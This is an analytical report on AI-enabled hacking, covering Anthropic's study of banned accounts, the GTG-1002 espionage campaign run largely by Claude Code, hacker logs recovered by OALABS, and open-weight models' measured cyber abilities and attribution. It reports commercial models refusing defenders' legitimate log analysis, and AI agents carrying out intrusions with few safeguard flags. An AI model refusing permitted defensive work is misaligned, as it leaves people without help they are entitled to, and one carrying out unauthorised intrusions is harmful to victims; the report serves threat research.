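Anthropic has also tried to describe misuse across many accounts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. They summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. This gave them 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories.

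Anthropic then gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Anthropic chose addition so that a user who clearly means harm and has built working malware still gets a score above zero when there is no known victim. As a result, the score ranks how much a user's work with AI should worry defenders, but it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

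| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack capabilities of any kind | 69% |
| Writing malware (included in the line above) | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of this is preparation. The 54 accounts in the last row had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, which gives such techniques a high weight.

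A hacker's skill was only weakly correlated with the score. Skill is one of the score's inputs, so the researchers removed it from the score before comparing the two, and found a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

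The most quoted result is a rise in risk, with 33.5 per cent of accounts scored as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed. There were about five higher-risk accounts for every ten lower-risk ones in the first half, and about thirteen in the second. If the real mix of misuse had stayed the same, Anthropic would need to have become roughly two and a half times better at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to the others, to produce the whole rise. Anthropic did improve its classifiers after the espionage operation, which fell early in the second half, but an improvement that large in six months would be a big change, so some of the rise is probably real.

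These data do not show how common misuse is, because a set of banned accounts excludes everyone who misuses Claude without being caught. The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned. The study treats each account as one "actor", although a relay account can serve a dozen strangers and one company can run thousands of accounts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), adds that the most capable hackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic is watching, so the data probably understates what they do. The figure of 56 per cent describes only the accounts that Anthropic caught and understood, not hackers in general.

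### The November 2025 operation

Anthropic uses the name GTG-1002 for the Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage operation. It gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, even though dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques as the group's 30. Anthropic attributed the higher score to how the hackers had connected the steps of an attack, which let Claude Code carry it forward largely by itself.

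The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work. According to Anthropic's announcement, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from scouting to attacking. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

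Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90 per cent figure from the pace and pattern of requests. In the report, it is a share of tactical work, while Graham told Congress that it was a share of the work that "previously required humans to do". Neither version seems to include the software that fed tasks to Claude and kept track of the results. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built this software and that it was the hardest part of the system. He also said that after Claude scouted a target, it did not continue until a person had reviewed its findings.

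Other figures were also unreliable. Anthropic first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said the group targeted about 30.

Critics mostly complained about what Anthropic left out. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, so that others can search their own networks for them. Anthropic published none. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein said that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs but did not want to release them to the public.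 The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated.

Some doubted the story itself, asking why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely watched model when China has its own. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that they thought Claude was better than Chinese models. Chinese hackers and AI companies have since gone to great trouble to reach Claude through pooled accounts and relays, which suggests that they think so too.

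Later evidence makes the claim of autonomy easier to believe. In the July 2026 tests, models broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Session logs from the Aurora ransomware server and Google's November report of a fully automated attack also support the claim. These cases involved newer models or different hackers, so they do not confirm what Claude did in September 2025. Anthropic also says that the group's way of working has "proliferated across every class of actors" it investigated, and its September 2026 report does include indicators of compromise.

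Later statements have added little support for the attribution. Graham repeated it under oath, which gives him a strong reason to be accurate, but he works for Anthropic and drew on the same investigation. Klein said there was further evidence pointing to China that he could not disclose. Public reporting makes a strong case that GTG-1002 used AI and a plausible but uncheckable case that a state sponsored it.

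### Logs from a hacker's own server

In June 2026 the malware research group OALABS published evidence that no AI provider had selected. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a hacker who broke into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and used it as a base. Before cleaning up the server, the friend copied the hacker's working directory. It held logs of more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, along with tools and records that documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

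Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a hacker who did not seem to know very much. He often gave Claude vague instructions and let it work out the rest. He also asked it to edit his CV, which contained his full name and education history, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. The researchers think he is a young man in Addis Ababa. They found nothing to show that he made any money, and they report no tie to a state.

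Claude flagged nine policy violations across those sessions and Codex flagged one, mostly when the hacker asked how to profit from the stolen data. Ten is very few, but the logs record only the hacker's side, so either company might have been monitoring the account without telling its user. OALABS also notes that both models were at least a generation old.

Testers hired to break into a firm's network and criminals who break in uninvited may run the same commands in the same order. The difference is the owner's permission, and the model has no access to the contract. OALABS had reached a similar conclusion from a leaked manual of the Conti gang, where often the only difference was who paid for the report. One of its researchers doubts that people can reliably tell the two apart either. Asking how much stolen data would sell for is less ambiguous, which fits with where most of the violations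 occurred. OALABS opposes broader refusals because they would hinder legitimate testers while criminals moved to less restrictive models. Identity checks, one of the controls providers can apply, might supply some of the missing context.

The hacker had copied his Claude installation from the server of a software developer, who had been using it to design websites. Anthropic's records would presumably have made it look as if a web designer had started hacking in February 2026. The 832-account study covers that month, but its data is anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes this account.

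A second collection of logs comes from Cisco Talos, the security research team of the networking company Cisco, which studied files that hackers had left exposed online. The researchers concluded that a hacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can add. Novices produced tools that partly worked but could not improve them, while skilled hackers built sophisticated platforms and automated the search for unknown flaws. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker, probably a novice or intermediate programmer, whose AI-built system scanned 9,180 computers and took login details and source code from 54, or about 0.6 per cent. Even at that rate, 54 break-ins is a lot of damage for someone of modest skill.

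Anthropic, by contrast, said in September 2026 that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", and the case of the hacker in Addis Ababa seems to support this. Anthropic and Cisco Talos disagree partly because they assessed different things. Anthropic's risk score rates how worrying a user's work with AI is, while Cisco Talos judged the quality of what the hackers ended up with, so a novice can score high and still have a tool that barely works.

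Recovered logs are also a biased sample, because they come only from hackers careless enough to leave them where others could find them. A disciplined intelligence unit is unlikely to appear in them.

### Incentives to publish and to keep quiet

Providers have something to gain from a dramatic report, which advertises a powerful model and can support the company's political positions. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta published open-weight models, so LeCun had an interest too. Anthropic's November report made no argument about regulating open models, but it did argue that defenders need Claude. A month later, Graham used the case before Congress to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China.

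OpenAI had a stake in its June 2026 report as well. One of the two campaigns it described criticised the construction of data centres, on which OpenAI's business depends, and the network behind the other had probably spread false claims that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. But OpenAI put this second campaign in the lowest category on its scale of impact and found that most of its posts had received little or no response. Publishing those findings suggests that OpenAI was not trying to cause alarm.

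Providers have equally strong reasons to stay silent. With every case it publishes, a provider admits to customers, regulators and investors that somebody misused its product, sometimes for weeks. Outsiders cannot see the cases a provider leaves out, so they cannot tell which pressure usually prevails. Statements that nothing happened deserve particular care. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and partly credited their safeguards. That may well be right, but a provider that failed to detect such hacking would write the same thing.

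Details that embarrass the company reporting them are easier to trust. Anthropic volunteered that Claude had invented results during the 2025 operation, and it publicly corrected its claim about speed.

### Estimating uplift

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Measuring uplift requires comparing an operation with the same operation carried out without the model, and no such comparison exists for GTG-1002's campaign. Graham testified that Claude let one operator do the work of a team of ten, but he called this a "preliminary estimate". Klein had given the same figure a month earlier, but both men work for Anthropic, so their statements count as one estimate.

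To measure uplift, researchers would have to give the same task to similar people with and without a model and compare the results. They can do this with volunteers in a laboratory, but not with a foreign intelligence service. Threat reports instead infer uplift from signs such as the number of victims, the speed of the work or a user's evident lack of skill. Guru and colleagues remark that the median account's 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago. That could suggest uplift, but they have no matching sample from five years ago, and ready-made hacking tools have also improved since then.

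Lack of skill is probably the best of these signs. The OALABS logs contain both what the hacker asked for and what Claude worked out for itself, and he plainly could not have done some of the work alone. Yet OALABS thought less restrictive models could probably have done the same work. A hacker may therefore gain a lot from having an AI model but little from having Claude in particular, and a ban removes only the gain from Claude.

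### New abilities or more speed

For much of 2025 OpenAI said that AI made attackers faster without giving them new abilities. In October it wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks", and OpenAI (2025) found no evidence of new tactics. Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case it disrupted, according to Scripps News. Anthropic's evidence from the same autumn conflicts with this less than the headlines suggested. Graham testified that GTG-1002 had used no fundamentally new techniques and had applied known ones at scale. Scale still matters, whether or not it counts as a new ability, because if one person can do the work of ten, a small proxy group can carry out operations that it otherwise could not.

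In an April 2026 cybersecurity plan, OpenAI wrote that advanced AI with hacking abilities would "almost certainly" become available worldwide, and that the open question was whether democracies could use their temporary lead to strengthen their defences first. The 2025 statements described what hackers had done with that year's models, so the plan does not contradict them, but it does limit how far anyone should rely on them now. OpenAI's threat reports of February and June 2026 did not revisit how hackers use its models, because neither included a hacking case. The February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covered scams and covert influence, and the June report covered only influence operations.

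Most of the evidence since then comes from elsewhere. Google believes that criminals used a model to find an unknown flaw and write an exploit for it, and Cisco Talos has seen skilled hackers automate that kind of search. If both are right, "incremental efficiency gains" no longer describes the best-equipped users, though it may still describe most others.

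## What openly released models change

Once people run an open-weight model on their own machines, there are no provider logs for investigators to read and no accounts to ban. If researchers later find a weakness in the safeguards, the developer can fix the next version but cannot update the copies people already have. It also cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

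These losses are smaller when people use an open-weight model through a hosting service, as many do because the largest models need expensive hardware. The host can log requests and close accounts, much as the provider of a closed model can. But a banned user can go to another host that offers the same model.

Once a model's weights are released, the developer's remaining protection is whatever it built into them, mainly training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can change this behavior. With a closed model, classifiers and staff may also notice a user who keeps probing, but the developer can't monitor a copy running on a user's own machine. Refusals still discourage people who use the model unmodified. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic analysis of release decisions, treats this effect on casual misuse as the main value of refusals and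 assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove them.

A developer can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this in October 2026, and AI testers have since measured the result.

### The July 2026 study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covered two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

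The institute first used 70 short tasks that each test a narrow skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking weak cryptography. It graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

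The other test was a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 sequential steps across about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and works alone for up to 100 million tokens. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even at release.

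The institute concluded that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The earlier range comes from internal tests, and Commey notes that the institute has not published the results for each model, so outsiders cannot check how much the gap narrowed. A gap of this size is plausible, since UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on outside data about general ability, had put it at 4 to 8 months.

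The institute considers the network result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. When a model stalls, the results also do not show whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long job. The simulated network had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Real defenders would probably have caught some of these runs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. However, the institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to them.

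Measuring the lag in months also leaves out how much models improved in that time. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. GLM-5.2 was released later but did not match either of them. The institute warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

The open models were cheaper to run. A full 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks, the institute compared prices only where both models in a pair had succeeded every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

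The $1.19 run is a smaller saving than its price suggests, because DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on the network as the models that cost $85. All these figures use the developers' advertised prices, although the institute ran the open models through other companies, and they leave out the attacker's labour. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that a cheap model can raise the total cost if it produces more false leads, because somebody has to check them.

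### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Before the weights were released, the UK institute tested the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a joint assessment that CAISI (2026) published on 23 July, the two institutes found K3 better than any earlier open model but well behind the best closed ones.

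ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 got to step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models managed six and seven. An attacker who can afford one run can probably afford ten, so a success rate of one in ten could still be useful to them.

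Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports this picture with a different test, on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of the test in early 2026, and K3 did the same within months. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, thinks the remaining gap is due less to hacking knowledge than to reliability over a long operation.

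In the joint assessment, the testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any task. A hacker who signs up for a closed model gets it with the safeguards on, so for that hacker K3 was closer to the frontier than these scores suggest.

Open models may already have caught up with closed ones on defensive work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 19 open and 7 closed models on a benchmark about cyber threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. The two best open models matched or beat the two strongest closed ones, one of them at less than a tenth of the cost. The benchmark normally limits how many messages a model may exchange and gives it zero if it runs out, even for stages it has already passed. The paper removed that limit. Some of the earlier difference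 between models may therefore have come from how quickly they finished.

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed hacking-related data from the model's training material and practice environments while keeping its general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

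K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking despite the precaution. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than the earlier one. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and cost about $42 per successful run. One of the networks had antivirus software running on every machine.

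Moonshot's filtering may still have reduced what K3.1 Pro could do, but nobody outside the company has an unfiltered version to compare it with. So much ability probably survived for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, which could already hack. Second, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), the UK institute suggested in April that hacking skill may be a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer cannot remove much of it without making the model worse at ordinary work. Moonshot technically kept its promise, because Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model by then.

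The institute's results, counted from the release of the closed model, now look like this:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to the model's release, 5 to its weights |

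The institute says the gap has "broadly held", but anyone can now download a model with something like the jump in ability that closed models made in spring 2026.

### Distillation

Chinese developers may be keeping up partly by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Originally, a small "student" model learned to copy the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gave to each possible answer. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities in a closed model, so they send it large numbers of prompts and train the student on the replies. They can also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts. Both methods spare the developer the much greater expense of producing examples of good work itself.

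On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to CNN, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and others earlier that month in a memo to a US House committee. None of the three companies had responded publicly to Anthropic when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude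 distillation*.

The dispute became diplomatic in July, when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the charge and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Some researchers complained that Washington had shown no evidence, and others pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

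Anthropic's February evidence that the companies used its model is fairly strong, since it comes from its own records, but the evidence that this made their models much better is weak. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that DeepSeek made only about 1 per cent of the exchanges and yet has one of China's most powerful models. Sokhansanj also objects to the word "theft", because a distiller sees only what the model returns to its users, and American companies distil each other's models too, as Elon Musk acknowledged in court. He thinks the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's hidden reasoning, but he sees no evidence of that. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, but does not say it succeeded.

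The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at building attacks than the best closed models. This would make sense if K3 had learned from the answers of another model that held back on hacking. But a company that had not trained its model on such work would get the same scores, so they don't show whether distillation was the cause.

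Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards. Monitoring and classifiers don't carry over, because they run outside the teacher and are not part of its answers. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study whether refusals carry over and how much dangerous ability distillation transfers.

If distillation matters a great deal, releasing a closed model helps its imitators, and a company that keeps its strongest model private withholds it from imitators as well as hackers. Open models could then stay close behind closed ones but would not easily overtake them.

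### Hostile use on record

Few cases of hackers using open-weight models have been published. The clearest is still the malware that the Russian group APT28 used against Ukraine in June 2025, which Google Threat Intelligence Group calls PROMPTSTEAL and Ukraine's computer emergency team calls LAMEHUG. It posed as an image generator. While the victim answered its questions about pictures, it ran commands written by the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to gather details of the computer and copy documents for the hackers. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

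The model's contribution was modest, since a programmer could have written those commands into the malware in advance. Using an open-weight model also did not give APT28 much secrecy, because Hugging Face hosted the model and handled every request. Hugging Face could also have cut off access.

The China-linked group UNC6508 comes closer to the case that worries governments, because it installs open-weight models in its victims' cloud accounts, where no model provider sees its requests. There is also evidence of intention in plans that OpenAI read in February 2026, in which a person associated with Chinese law enforcement favoured running Chinese models locally. The evidence on criminal groups is mostly forum talk. PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that has a language model write its scripts as it runs, should not be counted, because Google lists it as a proof of concept and the record should exclude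 malware that only demonstrates an idea.

We should expect little evidence of hackers using openly released models, even if the practice were common. Anthropic and OpenAI find misuse in their own logs, but a model running on a hacker's own machine leaves no logs with either company. Victims can see the commands that ran on their computers but can seldom tell what wrote them. Bitdefender, for instance, could not tell which model the 3AM affiliate had used against British schools. APT28's case came to light because the malware itself contained the requests to the model.

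But the record would look just as thin if hackers had little interest in open models. The best evidence on that comes from logs that hackers left on servers, because no AI provider selected them. The sessions that OALABS recovered used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and the Aurora ransomware operator used a Claude model. Those hackers were working in the first half of 2026, before Kimi K3, and could get the better tools for little or no money. Careless hackers evidently preferred closed models then, but it is unknown whether careful ones did, and there is hardly any evidence yet from the months since K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Shared models also make groups harder to tell apart, which complicates attribution.

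### What defenders gain

Open weights also help defenders in ways a provider cannot. An organisation can run the model privately so that no data leaves its control, adapt it to its own work, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. The UK institute needs access to weights for some of its safety research. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines.

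Openly released models can help defenders when commercial models refuse, as Hugging Face found after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. According to Commey, they first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack code. They finished the job with GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) identifies the model that refused as Anthropic's Opus, though Hugging Face did not name the providers. This single incident does not show how often commercial models refuse to help defenders. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted local model in reserve.

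### Whether delay is worth having

Guarding a closed model may seem a waste of effort if a comparable open model is always a few months away. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, made this argument in June 2026, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He thinks strict safeguards on closed models achieve little because ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model. He wants governments to focus on tightening the security of their own and companies' systems, and to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

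Uren's main example, a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies, used closed models. Uren asserts that Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally, would have done as well, but he didn't test this. His forecast has held up better than his example, since an open model matched Mythos 5 in the UK tests less than six months later.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for Kimi K3, and K3.1 Pro is in the same size class, so neither will run on a desktop. An intelligence service can afford that hardware, but a volunteer on Telegram would have to rent access from a host, so there would again be a company able to keep logs.

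The UK institute accepts that open models will catch up, and values the gap because it gives defenders a short time to prepare. Commey's analysis helps show when that works. It assumes each group has a fixed yearly chance of getting an equivalent model by other means, such as theft, resale, distillation or a foreign release. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

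At those rates, 61 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would have an equivalent model after a year of restriction. Publishing the weights immediately would give the model to the remaining 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders, so it would help defenders more if both groups got equal use from it. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Opportunists have no other way to get such a model, so a release would give them nearly all of its benefit, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

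Withholding model weights hinders some state-linked groups more than others. A Russian or Chinese intelligence unit can already reach closed models through pooled accounts, relays or stolen keys, so withholding weights makes fairly little difference to it. Patriotic volunteers and small gangs have fewer routes, so delaying the release of weights does more to hold them back. Uren's argument therefore holds best for the services that direct proxies and less well for many of the proxies.

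*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that restricting models overlooks the software and expertise around them, but it raises a related objection to its own argument. Its system found all nine target flaws with expert help and none by itself, which suggests that restriction still holds back a typical attacker who has no such help. But expertise is also becoming easier to copy. Anthropic reports that anyone can now download frameworks that supply much of the supporting software that the suspected state hackers it identified had to build in 2025.

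A delay protects a defender only if the defender acts before the attackers get the model. Commey's model puts a number on this for a developer that gives selected defenders early access and then publishes:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here P is the chance that a defender has protection in place before attackers have the model, μ is how many times a year a defender could deploy it at its usual speed, λ is the attackers' rate of finding a substitute, and τ is the head start in years. With the baseline λ of 0.95 and a head start of five months, about the present gap, a defender who needs six months on average to deploy (μ = 2) has protection in place first 48 per cent of the time. Doubling the head start to ten months raises that to 62 per cent, but halving the deployment time to three months instead raises it to 71 per cent.

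So a five-month delay is worth having, but defenders would gain more from working faster than from a longer delay. But finding a flaw with AI takes much less time than getting thousands of organisations to install the fix. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects AI-assisted reports of software flaws, checks them and passes them to the government and companies that run critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone had repaired the flaws.

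## Attributing an operation when tools and skills are shared

Attribution means deciding who is responsible for an operation, but technicians, ministers and lawyers use the word for different questions. Technicians try to identify who carried out the operation. Ministers decide whether to accuse another government in public. Lawyers ask whether a person is guilty, or whether a state is legally responsible for what a group did. Shared AI models mostly affect the technical question, though the answers to the others depend on it.

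In technical attribution, analysts usually group break-ins that share tools, servers and habits under one label, then try to connect that label with an organisation. In July 2026, French officials accused Centre 16 of Russia's FSB, and in particular its Unit 61240, of spying on French ministries. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) separates the label from the organisation. It uses "Turla" as the name of an "intrusion set", a body of methods and tools, and identifies the FSB as the organisation that uses it.

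French also has separate words for the technical and political decisions. Technical agencies publish an *imputation*, and the foreign ministry issues a declaration of *attribution*. In the Turla case, the French government's computer emergency team published the technical account (CERT-FR, 2026). The French foreign minister and the EU's foreign policy chief made separate formal accusations on 13 July.

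A government can know who attacked it and say nothing, perhaps to protect an informant or a negotiation. It can also accuse a state on evidence that a technical analyst would find insufficient, because ministers may also weigh motive and history, as Healey urged. Legal attribution is stricter. Prosecutors have to prove what particular people did, and international law has its own tests for when a state is responsible for the acts of people outside its government. A minister can therefore be right about which gang carried out an attack and still have no legal claim against the country that shelters it.

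### What AI does to the evidence

Analysts rarely have a single decisive clue, so they combine several kinds, and AI does not affect them all in the same way.

| Evidence | What analysts look for | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Servers and web addresses that recur across operations | Weakens it somewhat, but adds traces of contact with AI services |
| Code | Reused malware and a programmer's habits | Weakens it |
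| Language | Comments, mistakes and phrasing that suggest a native tongue | Weakens it at the victim's end, adds to it at the provider's |
| Working hours | Activity that fits a time zone and its holidays | Weakens it where agents run unattended |
| Targets | Victims and files that interest a particular government | Mostly leaves it alone |
| Skill | Techniques that few groups can manage | Weakens it most |
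| Human sources | Informants, leaks, arrests and confessions | Leaves it alone |

Code used to be a good clue to who was behind an attack because malware takes time to write, so hackers reused it. The suspected Russian spies whom Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had AI agents rebuild their malware whenever security software caught it, which leaves analysts less code to match. Models also leave their own patterns in the code they write. Google concluded from the tutorial-style notes in the criminals' zero-day exploit that a model had written it, but the notes did not identify who had used the model.

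Hackers increasingly share whole systems as well as code. Sabin (2026) reports in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber war* that a China-linked group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used an AI-powered tool against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike obtained the tool and tried it, so its use in an attack does not prove that Vapor Panda was responsible.

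Hackers were faking evidence long before they could use capable AI models. When Russian military intelligence sabotaged the 2018 Winter Olympics, its hackers planted traces in their malware that pointed to North Korea, and some analysts were briefly misled. That forgery took expertise, but a model can write comments in any major language and imitate a style on request. One or two foreign phrases in a script are therefore weaker evidence of who wrote it, including the Russian comments in the code behind November's fully automated attack.

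Hackers' working hours still help analysts attribute an operation when a person has to approve the next step. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, kept office hours even though Claude did most of its work. Working hours will become less useful if hackers stop reviewing what their agents find. Analysts can now also use timing to look for AI involvement. Bitdefender used the gaps between commands in the 3AM attack to guess which ones a model had written.

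Access to AI models doesn't change what a government wants to know, so targets have kept most of their value as evidence of who is behind an operation. Agents make it easy to sweep up victims of no particular interest, which makes this evidence slightly less clear. For instance, the Changsha team's mixture of foreign ministries and Chinese companies fits a state customer and several other explanations.

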